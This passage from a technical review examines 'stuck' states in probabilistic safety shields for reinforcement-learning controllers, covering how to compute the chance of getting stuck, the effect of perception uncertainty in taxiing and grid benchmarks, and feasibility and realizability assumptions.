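The guarantee still holds in the taxiing test under the same recount, though narrowly. At the same level over 20 steps, the guarantee is 35.8%. With randomly drawn error rates, 34% of the runs failed and 26.5% got stuck, which leaves 39.5% safe if every stuck run counts as a failure. These runs used a controller trained to avoid failure, and a worst-case controller could do worse.

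### Putting the fallback into the test

Some guarantees need no separate term for stuck states because the safety check already accounts for what the system will do when the agent's action fails it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes that the system starts in a safe region where a backup policy can keep it. At step t, the agent may act only if the backup policy could afterwards return the system to that region within a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − ε_t. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The probability of failure over the run is then at most the sum of ε_t over all steps.

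*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a similar test for systems with finitely many states. The shield calculates the risk of taking the agent's action once and then following the backup policy. If that risk is too high for the current step, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

Adding up the step limits gives almost the same figures as multiplying success probabilities. For a total risk of 5% over 30 steps, equal step limits are 0.167% each, while Theorem 1 requires a λ of at most 0.171%. Scarbro and colleagues' shield differs from *RECREG* in that it does not make the controller follow the policy used for the prediction. In *RECREG*, that policy takes over when the agent's next action fails the test, and the previous test already covered its risk.

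Goodall and Belardinelli's method can also cover an unlimited operating time, for which q^T would fall to zero at any fixed λ above zero. It shrinks the step limits over time so that their infinite sum stays within the total allowance. The test for later actions therefore gets stricter, and the backup policy may have to take over more often. The method also has its own version of the initially-safe premise, which requires that, from every initial state, the backup policy alone keeps the risk of ever failing below the total allowance.

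## How likely can getting stuck be, and how is it computed?

The weaker guarantee for systems that can get stuck contains a number p, an upper bound on the probability that an obedient controller gets stuck while it still has steps to take. Unlike q^T, p has no useful formula that depends only on the shield's settings, but a computer can find the smallest valid p for a particular model if the model is small enough.

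### No general bound below 1

In the earlier example, "go" leads from B to the stuck state X with probability 10/11. Small changes to the example can bring this probability as close to 1 as one likes. Let the best action in X score q − ε, where ε is a small positive number, and let γ be the probability that "go" leads to the haven. Then "go" scores

γ · 1 + (1 − γ) · (q − ε).

The shield allows "go" if this is at least q, which means that γ must be at least ε/(λ + ε). With the smallest such γ, the agent gets stuck with probability

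1 − γ = λ/(λ + ε).

For λ = 0.1, this gives:

| Shortfall in X (ε) | Probability of the haven (γ) | Probability of getting stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The probability of getting stuck tends to 1 as ε shrinks, and the same happens at any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. In the corridor, an agent that enters with too short a lookahead gets stuck with probability exactly 1.

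With an unlimited lookahead, no controller can be certain to get stuck within a fixed number of steps. If an action passes, the average value of the next states is at least q, so at least one of them has a value of at least q and is not stuck. But the chance of avoiding stuck states can still approach zero over time. Suppose B also has a harmless action, "wait", and "go" leads back to B instead of to the haven. B now has the value 1, so "go" scores the same as before. With ε = 0.01, a controller that keeps choosing "go" is stuck with probability 0.909 after one step, 0.992 after two and 0.999 after three.

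Scarbro and colleagues' entrapment construction leads to the same conclusion. They fix the risk limit and the lookahead, then choose the model's probabilities so that only the initial state has an allowed action. That action leads to a stuck state with probability 1 − γ, and they choose the smallest γ at which the shield still allows it. As ε tends to 0, the probability of getting stuck on the first step tends to 1.

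The paper's formula, in the notation used here, is γ = ε/(1 − q − ε). If the stuck state has the value q − ε and the alternative is perfectly safe, the correct denominator is 1 − q + ε, so the second minus sign is probably an error. The limit is the same with either sign.

### Why new settings are no general cure

Scarbro and colleagues built their example for one particular lookahead and risk limit, so a longer lookahead or a different risk limit removes the trap. However, for any new pair of settings, someone can build another model that traps the agent.

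The trap in the example with B and X works only if λ is at least 0.1 and below 0.1 + ε, and this range narrows as the trap becomes more certain. A model with several traps can cover a wider range of risk limits. Suppose B has eleven "go" actions, each leading to its own version of X or to the haven. The first trap works from λ = 0.05, each later one starts where the previous range ends, and every range is one ninth as wide as its lower limit. Together, the traps cover every risk limit from 5% to 15%. For any limit in that range, the shield allows an action that leads to a stuck state with probability 0.9, and a longer lookahead does not prevent this.

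The taxiway model shows that the effect of the lookahead can be unpredictable even without deliberate traps. In the table, q = 0.9, each decision counts as one step, and the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The last column gives the highest probability, over all obedient controllers, of getting stuck within three decisions.

| Lookahead | Stuck states, out of 15 | Highest probability of getting stuck |
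|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n = 1 | 2 | 0.819 |
| n = 2 to 5 | 6 | 0.093 |
| n = 6 | 8 | 0.9999 |

With n = 1, the controller can steer the aircraft into the stuck state at the far left. With n = 2, the shield blocks the last left turn of that manoeuvre, and only stray moves can take the aircraft there. Four more states become stuck, but the aircraft can reach them only by first passing through one of the other two stuck states.

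With n = 6, the aircraft is already stuck when it is one position left of the centreline and pointing left. That state has a value of 0.907 over six decisions but 0.898 over seven. A left-turn command on the centreline therefore passes with a score of 0.910, even though it leads to this state or its mirror image with probability 0.95.

Raising the risk limit λ from 0.1 to 0.2 would leave no state stuck at n = 1, but it would lower the guaranteed probability of staying safe over three decisions from 0.9³ = 0.729 to 0.8³ = 0.512.

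### Can the system get stuck at all?

For a known model, a search can decide whether the no-stuck premise of Theorem 1 holds. It first needs the shield's action set for every state, which comes from the values V_n. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Start a list that contains only the initial state.
2. Take a state from the list that has allowed actions. For each of these actions, add every next state that has a positive probability.
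3. Repeat until every such state on the list has had its turn. Do not continue from stuck or unsafe states.

The premise holds exactly when the finished list contains no stuck state. If the list contains one, a controller that takes only allowed actions can still reach that state with positive probability.

On the taxiway with n = 1, the first round finds the two states in which the aircraft is one position off the centreline and points outwards. The second round finds the stuck states at the far left and far right. When the search ends, its list contains nine of the 15 states, plus failure.

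This search is fast because it examines each allowed transition only once. It ignores the size of the probabilities, so a one-in-a-billion path to a stuck state counts as much as a likely one. If the operating time is limited, the search only has to cover the first T − 1 steps.

### The highest probability of getting stuck

If the search finds a stuck state, the next step is to calculate how likely the system is to reach one. Let R_k(s) be the highest probability, over all obedient controllers, of reaching a stuck state within k steps from s. It has the value 1 in stuck states and 0 in unsafe ones. In every other state, R_0(s) = 0 and

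R_{k+1}(s) = max over allowed a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · R_k(s′).

The required p is R_{T−1} in the initial state. The calculation is like the one for V_n, but it considers only allowed actions and maximizes the probability of getting stuck instead of the probability of staying safe. Controllers that choose at random or use the history of the run cannot exceed this maximum, because an average of the probabilities for several actions is never higher than the highest of them.

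In the original example with B and X, R is 1 in X and 0 in the haven, so

R_1(B) = 1/11 · 0 + 10/11 · 1 = 0.909.

Further steps change nothing, because the agent is then either stuck or safe forever. In the version where "go" leads back to B,

R_{k+1}(B) = 10/11 + 1/11 · R_k(B),

which gives the rising series 0.909, 0.992 and 0.999.

For an unlimited operating time, the computer repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. States that are not stuck must start with a value of 0. Otherwise, a harmless action such as "wait", which leaves the agent in the same state, would preserve that state's starting value.

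The same recursion works for one particular controller if its own choice of action replaces the maximum. The two results can be far apart. On the taxiway with q = 0.9 and n = 1, they are:

| Decisions | Worst obedient controller | Controller that always gives the safest command |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.819 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.896 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.936 | 0.057 |

The probability of getting stuck jumps at three decisions because the worst controller needs three turns to reach the far left deliberately. It never exceeds 0.945, however long the run, because the aircraft sometimes fails first.

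These figures show how much of the safety guarantee remains if nothing is known about the fallback. Over three decisions, getting stuck matters only in the first two, so p is 0.048 and the lower bound falls from 0.729 to 0.686. Over four decisions, p is 0.819 and no useful bound remains.

### Using a model checker

Programs called probabilistic model checkers automate these calculations. Scarbro and colleagues used one called PRISM. PRISM's *The P operator* describes a query, written Pmax=?, for the highest probability of an event over all policies. PRISM can also generate a policy that attains this probability, so an engineer can see which allowed actions lead to the stuck state. Adding a time limit to the query gives p for a chosen operating time.

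In their taxiway experiments, Scarbro and colleagues computed the highest probability of getting stuck within a set number of steps, from 1 to 30. Their models included errors in reading the camera images. One-step calculations took less than 0.01 seconds on average, and 30-step calculations took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds.

The probability of failure can be misleading on its own. By default, PRISM gives any state that has no outgoing transitions a transition back to itself. For stuck states, this amounts to the halting reading, under which the system never fails. The reported failure probability may therefore be low because the system often gets stuck.

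PRISM labels these states "deadlock", so a separate query can compute how likely the system is to reach them. The query may have to exclude unsafe states, which can also lack outgoing transitions, as they do in Scarbro and colleagues' taxiway program.

### What the calculation depends on

The computed probability of getting stuck is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. An accurate model of the environment is the central assumption of shielding, according to a lecture description from ECOOP (2026), a programming conference. Heck and colleagues similarly describe a shield's decisions as safe "within the assumed model".

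The list of stuck states is correct even if the model is wrong, because the shield uses the same model to decide which actions pass. The search for reachable states is still correct if the probabilities are wrong, as long as the model includes every transition that can really happen. But the value of p depends on the probabilities themselves. Suppose each kind of stray move on the taxiway really has a probability of 0.1, but the shield still uses 0.05. With n = 1, a controller that always gives the safest command then gets stuck within two decisions in one run out of 50 instead of one out of 200.

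Intervals can account for some of this uncertainty. Scarbro and Mangal use data to estimate an interval for the probability of each perception error, but they assume the probabilities of the system's movements are known exactly. An engineer could use intervals for those too. For a fixed shield, the worst values within the intervals would give a valid upper bound on p if the true values lie inside them.

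The other limit is size, because the calculation has to cover every state the system can reach. One taxiing aircraft has 15 states, two have 225 and ten have about 577 billion. Perception errors make the problem larger. Scarbro and colleagues' shield for uncertain perception assigns actions to sets of possible states, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states the perception system has to distinguish. They suggest computing the shield during operation, only for the sets that occur, which saves work but does not provide p before deployment.

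Simulation can handle larger models but tests only the controllers that engineers run. If a controller never gets stuck in 1,000 independent runs, its probability of getting stuck is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the controller tested, and the worst obedient controller could get stuck much more often.

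## How does uncertain perception create stuck states, and how often in experiments?

The stuck states described so far arise even when the controller has its exact position. A real aircraft has to estimate its position from camera images, and the estimate may be uncertain. The aircraft can then run out of allowed actions in places where the shield would allow one if it had the correct position. In experiments with such systems, the share of runs in which this happened has ranged from none to all.

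### No action suits every likely state

On the taxiway with q = 0.9 and n = 0, none of the 15 states is stuck. Suppose a camera image shows clearly that the aircraft is at the far left, but leaves open whether it points left or right. The commands score as follows:

| True state | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left, pointing left | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Far left, pointing right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

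Each row has a command that scores at least 0.9, but no command scores that high in both rows. A shield that only allows commands that pass in both cases therefore blocks every command.

Most confusions between taxiway states do less harm. Going straight scores at least 0.95 in every state except far left pointing left and far right pointing right. When perception rules out those two states, at least one command is always allowed, however uncertain the estimate is among the rest.

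Whether an agent gets stuck in this way depends on its information as well as its true state. An aircraft in the middle of the taxiway can get stuck because of one blurred image, and the next image may free it. Searching only the model's true states will not find such cases. To find them, the model also has to include how often the perception system confuses one state with another.

### Prediction sets

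Scarbro and colleagues deal with the uncertainty by replacing the perception network's single best guess with a set of guesses. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that adjusts the size of the set so that it contains the truth with a chosen probability, called the coverage. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the trained network on calibration images whose true states are known, and record the probability the network gave to the true state each time.
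2. Choose a cut-off low enough that the true state lies above it in the desired share of images, say 95%.
3. In operation, predict every state whose probability lies above the cut-off.

The conformal shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state of the predicted set. In symbols, if Δ(s) is the set of actions allowed in state s, then for a predicted set B the shield allows

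∩ Δ(s), taken over all s in B.

Adding a state to B can remove actions from this intersection but never add any. Always predicting all 15 states would guarantee full coverage, but the taxiway shield would then never allow a command.

The coverage guarantee assumes that images in operation come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues photographed the taxiway from random positions, whereas a shielded controller spends more time in some positions than in others. They propose recalibrating repeatedly on images from shielded runs, but leave this to future work, along with a proof that the shield then meets its limit at each step.

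### The taxiing experiments

Scarbro and colleagues took 5,500 images using a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. They trained the network on 60% of the images and kept 15% each for calibration and testing. Then they counted how often each prediction set occurred in each true state, added those frequencies to the taxiway model, and used PRISM to compute the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing.

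The experiments used the model and lookahead already described, with coverages of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995, required levels q of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and operating times T of up to 30. Each combination included three controllers: one that chose the safest allowed command, one that chose an allowed command at random, and one that chose the worst allowed command.

With the network's single best guess, the aircraft never got stuck, because the shield allowed at least one command in every state. Prediction sets generally made failure less likely, and higher coverage reduced it further. But higher coverage also produced larger sets, and more of them had no command that was acceptable for every possibility in the set. At a coverage of 0.95, the aircraft rarely got stuck and was more likely to finish than with the single guess. At the two higher coverages, it got stuck very often, so it was less likely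 to finish.

Scarbro and colleagues point out that some of the drop in failures occurred only because stuck runs ended before they could fail. Both failures and stuck states were more common in longer runs.

Raising q also led to more sticking in the experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the published program, in which a lookahead of 5 covers only one decision. Every command then scores either at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, so setting q to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 should allow the same commands. The shield in the experiments may have counted steps differently.

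The figures for the highest coverage also rest on few observations. The test set had about 825 images, so if the prediction set misses the true state 0.5% of the time, it misses on about four of them. The computed probability of failure then depends heavily on which states those four images came from.

### Keeping track of possible states

A prediction set uses only the latest image, but an agent can often narrow down its state by remembering where it was and what it did. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield that does this by keeping a list of all the states the agent could be in, called the belief support. After each action, the shield replaces the list with every state that the action could have led to and that could have produced the new sensor reading.

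The shield ignores probabilities. A support is winning if some policy, starting from any state in it, is certain to avoid failure and eventually reaches a goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every support that could come next is also winning.

Carr and colleagues include the goal because a shield that only has to avoid failure "may block all actions and create deadlocks". From a winning support, at least one action leads only to other winning supports. If the agent starts in a winning support, a shield that allows all such actions therefore always leaves it at least one. This result parallels the earlier one for zero risk and unlimited lookahead and has the same weakness, since there may be no winning support to start from.

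In six grid worlds, the shielded agents never broke a safety rule, while unshielded agents broke one in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes. In one world, Evade, the agent has to get past a moving robot and can scan its surroundings. At one point the shield blocks two of the agent's directions, and the agent scans, which narrows down the possible states.

The number of possible supports, like the number of possible prediction sets, grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide a large model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. They report that this works in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

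### Weighing the states by probability

A support-based shield treats a state with a probability of one in ten thousand the same as one with a probability of one half. Scarbro and Mangal's single-belief shield takes these probabilities into account. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state given all past readings and actions. It scores each action by adding up the probabilities of the states in which the ordinary shield allows that action, and the action passes if the total is at least a threshold β.

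For the aircraft at the far left, if the belief assigns probability 0.95 to pointing left and 0.05 to pointing right, a right turn scores 0.95 and passes at β = 0.9. A support-based or conformal shield that had to consider both states would block all three commands. But if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the right turn scores 0.6 and the other two commands score 0.4, so none passes and the aircraft is stuck.

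A belief's accuracy depends on the error rates used to compute it, so Scarbro and Mangal use intervals for those rates. Their interval-belief shield considers every belief that rates within the intervals could produce, and it allows an action only if the action reaches β under the worst of these beliefs.

They illustrate this with two states. The agent starts with a probability b between 0.4 and 0.6 of being in state 1. It then gets a reading that has probability w₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and w₂ between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is

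b · w₁ / (b · w₁ + (1 − b) · w₂),

which ranges from 0.538 to 0.871. Suppose one action is acceptable only in state 1 and the other only in state 2. In the worst case the first scores 0.538 and the second 0.129, so at β = 0.6 the agent is stuck. A single belief computed from the midpoints of the intervals would give the first action 0.727 and let it pass.

Some of the extra caution comes from approximating the set of possible beliefs. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to track, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler shape, with an upper and a lower bound on the probability of each state. This envelope contains every possible belief, but also some that no error rates could produce. In 200 taxiing runs, an action's worst score over the envelope was on average about 0.05 lower than its worst score over a sample of possible beliefs. The sample may miss the worst beliefs, so the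 true gap is probably smaller. But with β at 0.9, even a gap of a few hundredths can determine whether an action passes.

A version that needs less computation checks only sampled beliefs, 500 at a time. It runs on larger models but has no guarantee, because the sample may miss the belief that matters.

### Four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested these shields on four small systems. The counts include the failure state.

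| Benchmark | Task | States | Possible readings | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Keep an aircraft near the centreline | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | Cross a grid without entering certain cells | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without crashing or running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

In all four, the underlying shield for known states allows only actions that carry no risk of leaving a designated safe set. An agent with perfect perception could follow such a shield without getting stuck, so the stuck states here arise from imperfect perception.

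The controller was a neural network trained on each benchmark without a shield. When the shield blocked the controller's choice, a random allowed action replaced it. Each condition had 200 runs, each of which ended as failed, stuck or safe. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values of β between 0.5 and 0.95. For each shield, they reported the value with the fewest failures and, separately, the value with the most safe runs.

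The next table shows the results with the fewest failures when the error rates for each run were drawn at random from the intervals. Each cell gives the percentages of failed, stuck and safe runs. The first shield is like the single-belief shield but uses only the latest reading.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
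| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too large |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Interval beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too large | Too large |

The stuck rates range from 0% to 100%, depending mostly on how much a reading reveals about the state. In CartPole, a reading nearly identifies the state, and no shield got stuck. In Obstacle, many states that look alike require different moves. TaxiNet has as many readings as states, but its network often mistakes one state for another. The network's error rates come from real taxiing data.

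On TaxiNet, the support-based shield found no winning support, because some possible state always ruled out each command. It should have blocked every action, so it is odd that 9% of its runs ended in failure. On Obstacle, the shield that used only the latest reading never completed a run at this setting, while the single-belief shield, which also remembers past readings, completed almost a third.

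Scarbro and Mangal made Refuel harder by removing the readings that directly reveal a crash or an empty tank. They did this because a trained controller could solve the original version almost perfectly, which left a shield little to improve. The 100% stuck rate shows what can happen when an agent cannot observe the conditions that make it unsafe, but it is weak evidence of how common such systems are.

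### How much sticking was necessary?

The threshold β has a large effect, and the strictest setting was not always the safest. For the single-belief shield on TaxiNet, lowering β from 0.95 to 0.90 reduced sticking from 15.5% to 1% and raised safe runs from 49% to 63%. Failures rose by only one run in 200, from 35.5% to 36%, so almost all the sticking at 0.95 was unnecessary.

When β rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on TaxiNet, the interval-belief shield's failure rate rose from 25.5% to 34%, and its rate of getting stuck rose from 21.5% to 26.5%. This could partly be chance, as the standard error of each failure rate is about three percentage points. Another plausible cause is that a stricter shield overrides the controller more often, and the random replacement may be a worse move than the blocked one.

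On Refuel, the tradeoff between failing and getting stuck was starker. The shield that used only the latest reading had no failures at β = 0.90 but got stuck in 97.5% of runs. At β = 0.50 it never got stuck, 3% of runs failed and 97% were safe. The controller had learned to avoid failure, so it may account for much of that 97%. The tests included no runs without a shield, so they cannot separate the controller's effect from the shield's.

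A shield that is more cautious about a given history can still get stuck in fewer runs. On Obstacle, with both shields at β = 0.95, the sampled-belief shield got stuck in 86% of runs and the interval-belief shield in 80.5%. Given the same history, the sampled version should allow every action the interval version allows, because it checks fewer beliefs. The difference must come from chance or from the different situations the runs reached.

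Scarbro and Mangal also searched for error rates within the intervals that would cause as many failures as possible. With those error rates, the interval-belief shield's best setting on TaxiNet had a 27% failure rate and a 34.5% stuck rate. The figures for Obstacle hardly changed. The search used only five runs for each candidate set of error rates, so a more thorough search could probably find rates that cause more failures.

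Another set of TaxiNet tests varied the width of the intervals, which mattered less than β. With β = 0.9 and the harmful error rates, the interval-belief shield's lowest failure rate was 27%, with 19.5% of runs stuck, compared with 29.5% and 0.5% for the single-belief shield. In that comparison, the interval method's extra caution raised the share of stuck runs by 19 percentage points, while the reduction in failures was too small to tell apart from chance.

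These rates describe one trained controller per benchmark, and the thresholds were selected using the same runs that produced the results, so the rates are not upper bounds on p. They also do not show how often a full-sized aircraft or car would get stuck, since the largest of these models had 344 states.

### The conformal shield again

Scarbro and Mangal also ran the conformal shield on TaxiNet, using the image data from the 2025 experiments for every method. The results with randomly drawn error rates show the trade between failing and getting stuck in its most extreme form:

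| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Coverage 0.995 | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | Coverage 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval beliefs | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

Higher coverage seems to have reduced the conformal shield's failures mainly because more runs got stuck and ended before they could fail, as Scarbro and Mangal also conclude. The shield failed one-sixth as often at the higher coverage, but of the 200 runs at a coverage of 0.995, 171 got stuck, and 25 of the other 29 failed. That last proportion exaggerates the danger, because runs that fail early have less time to get stuck.

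The many failures at 0.95 are less surprising given the length of a run. If errors are independent, the chance that 20 prediction sets in a row all contain the true state is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A single set that omits the true state doesn't always cause a failure, but it lets the controller take an action that is unsafe in that state.

The belief shields' figures in this comparison are probably less precise than the conformal shield's. The paper reports 200 runs for every row, but its confidence intervals for the belief shields have the width expected from about 100 runs.

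### A guarantee that assumes an allowed action

The product bound by Scarbro and Mangal, mentioned earlier, applies to the interval-belief shield. Let C be the designated safe set, and let γ be a probability such that any acceptable action taken in C keeps the system in C with probability at least γ. (It plays the part of q in Theorem 1.) If the agent is certain to start in C and every action comes from the shield, the system stays in C for T steps with probability at least

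(βγ)^T.

The factor β comes from the envelope. If the intervals contain the true error rates, the envelope contains the belief that an agent that knew those rates would hold. Any action that passes the safety check is then acceptable in the true state with probability at least β.

The intervals come from a finite sample and may miss the true rates, so the theorem holds with a confidence level that the designer chooses when constructing the intervals. The proof also applies β to runs that have been safe so far, although the shield's test covers all runs with the same history. This difference does not affect the result if actions count as acceptable only inside C and the system cannot return to C after leaving it.

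The theorem assumes that every action comes from the shield, which takes the place of an explicit assumption that some action always passes the safety check. It does not limit how often no action passes or what the system does next.

In all four benchmarks γ is 1, so the bound is β^T. The earlier recount of Obstacle at β = 0.95 treated stuck runs as failures. Doing the same at the other thresholds shows where it parts from the paper's own count:

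| β | Guarantee over 25 steps | Runs that did not fail | Runs that finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.7% | about 88% | about 22% |
| 0.90 | 7.2% | about 88% | about 17% |
| 0.95 | 27.7% | 94.5% | 14% |

Raising β strengthens the guarantee on paper, but fewer runs finish. Between β = 0.90 and 0.95, the guarantee becomes higher than the share of runs that finish, and from there it depends on stuck runs staying safe. The earlier correction for stuck states, which subtracts (1 − h) · p, gives a rough idea of how often they must do so. With the measured stuck rate of 80.5% as p, the corrected bound is above zero only if the fallback keeps a stuck system safe at least 66% of the time.

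Counting stuck runs as non-failures is correct if the system can stop safely where it is. That may be true of a robot on a grid, but in CartPole the pole falls over if the cart stops moving. CartPole was the benchmark in which no run got stuck, so this way of counting did not affect its results.

*CoCoNav* (2026), a method for steering robots through crowds, bounds how often the robot comes too close to people in the long run, and the bound includes a term for moments when no action can be certified. The paper also warns that a planner can be left with no solution if it treats large prediction sets as hard constraints.

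### Other systems

The same tradeoff appears in systems with continuous controls, such as a steering angle. A safety filter for these systems typically looks for the permitted input closest to the one the controller proposes, and it is stuck if no input is permitted. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) compares several conditions for deciding which inputs to permit when random noise disturbs the system. The conditions that led to fewer safety violations generally ran out of permitted inputs at lower noise levels.

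Agents that cannot communicate face a further difficulty, because the safety of each agent's move depends on where the others are and what they do. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how often shields fail to offer any safe action in this setting. Each agent has to reach its own target on a small grid with obstacles, and no two agents may enter the same cell. An agent sees only the cells within a certain radius and the rough direction of its target.

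Without a shield, agents that moved at random collided in 73% to 99% of runs. With a shield designed to allow as many moves as possible, they never collided, but some runs ended because the shield had no action to offer:

| Grid and agents | Sight radius | No safe action | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, two agents | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 4 × 4, two agents | 1 | 0% | 90.6% |
| 3 × 3, three agents | 1 | 36.3% | 29.2% |
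| 4 × 4, three agents | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 4 × 4, three agents | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Letting agents see one cell farther reduced sticking from 41.4% to 2.2% for three agents on the larger grid, and eliminated it for two. Better sensors can thus sharply reduce sticking without allowing more failures, which no choice of threshold achieved in Obstacle.

Yang and Yoshida also tested a more conservative shield, which never ran out of actions and never let agents collide. It did this largely by keeping the agents where they were, and all of them reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs. An agent may therefore always have an allowed action and still not complete its task.

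## What do researchers assume to rule stuck states out?

Theorem 1 bounds the safety of a whole run only if no obedient controller can reach a stuck state. Other methods make similar assumptions under other names. These assumptions differ in which states must have an allowed action and in whether anyone can check this before the system runs. Designers can also use a procedure that builds the shield so that the assumption holds.

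### An allowed action in every state

The no-stuck premise of Scarbro and colleagues covers only reachable states, and the search described earlier can check it if the model is known.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes a stronger assumption, called feasibility, that every state has some action that passes the safety check. Unsafe states have to be an exception, because no action passes there. In the corridor with λ = 0 and n = 5, all five cells are stuck, so feasibility fails, but the no-stuck premise still holds because the shield never lets the agent in.

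Feasibility is easy to check, because the calculation that builds the shield also gives the score of the best action in every state. But the check applies to a model estimated from data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot try anything out. The method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, and it estimates an interval for the probability of each one. It then scores every action under the worst probabilities in those intervals. An interval extends on each side of the estimate by

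√( ln(2/δ) / 2N ),

where N is the number of times the action occurs in the data and δ is the accepted chance of error for one transition.

Suppose an action reaches the target with an estimated probability of 0.9 and otherwise fails, and q = 0.8. In a model with 100 transitions and a total error chance of 10%, δ is 0.001. The action then passes only if it appears in the data more than about 380 times. With less data, a state may have no passing action in the estimated model even though it has one in reality.

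The paper's experiments used a risk limit of 20% in three small benchmarks and 1% in a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states. The 1% limit is feasible only if every state has an action with a worst-case risk below 1%, including any state in which ghosts have cornered the agent. When no action passes, the implementation relaxes the limit. The paper's main theorem guarantees, with high confidence, that each allowed action meets the limit in the real system, but it assumes the limit is feasible, so it does not cover this case.

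### Realizability

Logicians call a requirement satisfiable if the system meets it under at least one course of events, and realizable if the controller can meet it whatever the environment does.

Suppose the valve in the water tank described earlier has just opened at 98 litres and must stay open for three seconds. The requirement is satisfiable from this point, because the tank does not overflow if little water arrives. But it is not realizable, because up to 6 litres may arrive before the valve can close.

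Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a proper shield as one that can return a safe action for every observation and every state of the shield's own memory. They credit Alshiekh and colleagues with an earlier method that builds such a shield from a logical specification. The construction guarantees a safe action in every such case, but it works only with discrete states and actions. A general-purpose solver can search for a safe action during operation, but it cannot guarantee in advance that one will exist.

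Kim and colleagues extend the idea to robots with continuous positions and speeds. Before deployment, a program tries to prove that the rules always leave an action available. If the proof fails, the designer has to change the rules or the system. The proof needs a model of the safety-relevant part of the robot's motion, which they assume to be deterministic. In general, the proof attempt may never finish, so they restrict the rules to a class for which it always finishes.

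Their main test is a robot that crosses an unknown area using lidar, a sensor that measures distances to obstacles. One set of rules prevents collisions, and a loop rule stops the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. The collision rules apparently always allow the robot to stand still, but the loop rule can forbid it.

Whether an action always remains depends on how many past actions the shield remembers and how finely it divides the possible actions into cells. Kim and colleagues ran 500 test episodes for each combination, without checking realizability first, and counted those in which the shield found no action:

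| Remembered actions | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The combination of 100 remembered actions and 30 cells never failed in testing, but the formal check found that it could. A likely reason is that 100 past actions can use up all 30 cells, but only if the robot stays in one small area for a long time. Zero failures in 500 episodes means only that the tested agent's failure rate is probably below about 0.6%. For their other experiments, Kim and colleagues used a combination that had passed the check, apparently 13 remembered actions and 30 cells.

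Realizability guarantees that some action satisfies the written rules, but those rules may not cover every danger. Four trained agents collided in 1% to 4% of runs without a shield and in none with one. An agent with no lidar input collided in 78% of runs without a shield. With a shield enforcing the full set of rules, it still collided in about 1%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the shield's limited information about the obstacles. They expect more lidar sensors to prevent these collisions.

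### A plan that ends somewhere safe

Engineers face a version of this problem in predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. They call a planning problem feasible if some plan satisfies all the limits, and recursively feasible if having such a plan now guarantees that one will exist at the next step.

The usual way to achieve this is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system within its limits forever. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, build a safety filter on this principle:

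1. Look for an N-step plan that respects the limits and ends in the terminal set. Among such plans, choose the one whose first move is closest to what the agent proposed, and make that move.
2. If no such plan exists, continue with a shorter one. The rest of the last successful plan is always available.
3. If the plan runs out, the system is in the terminal set, and the known controller takes over.

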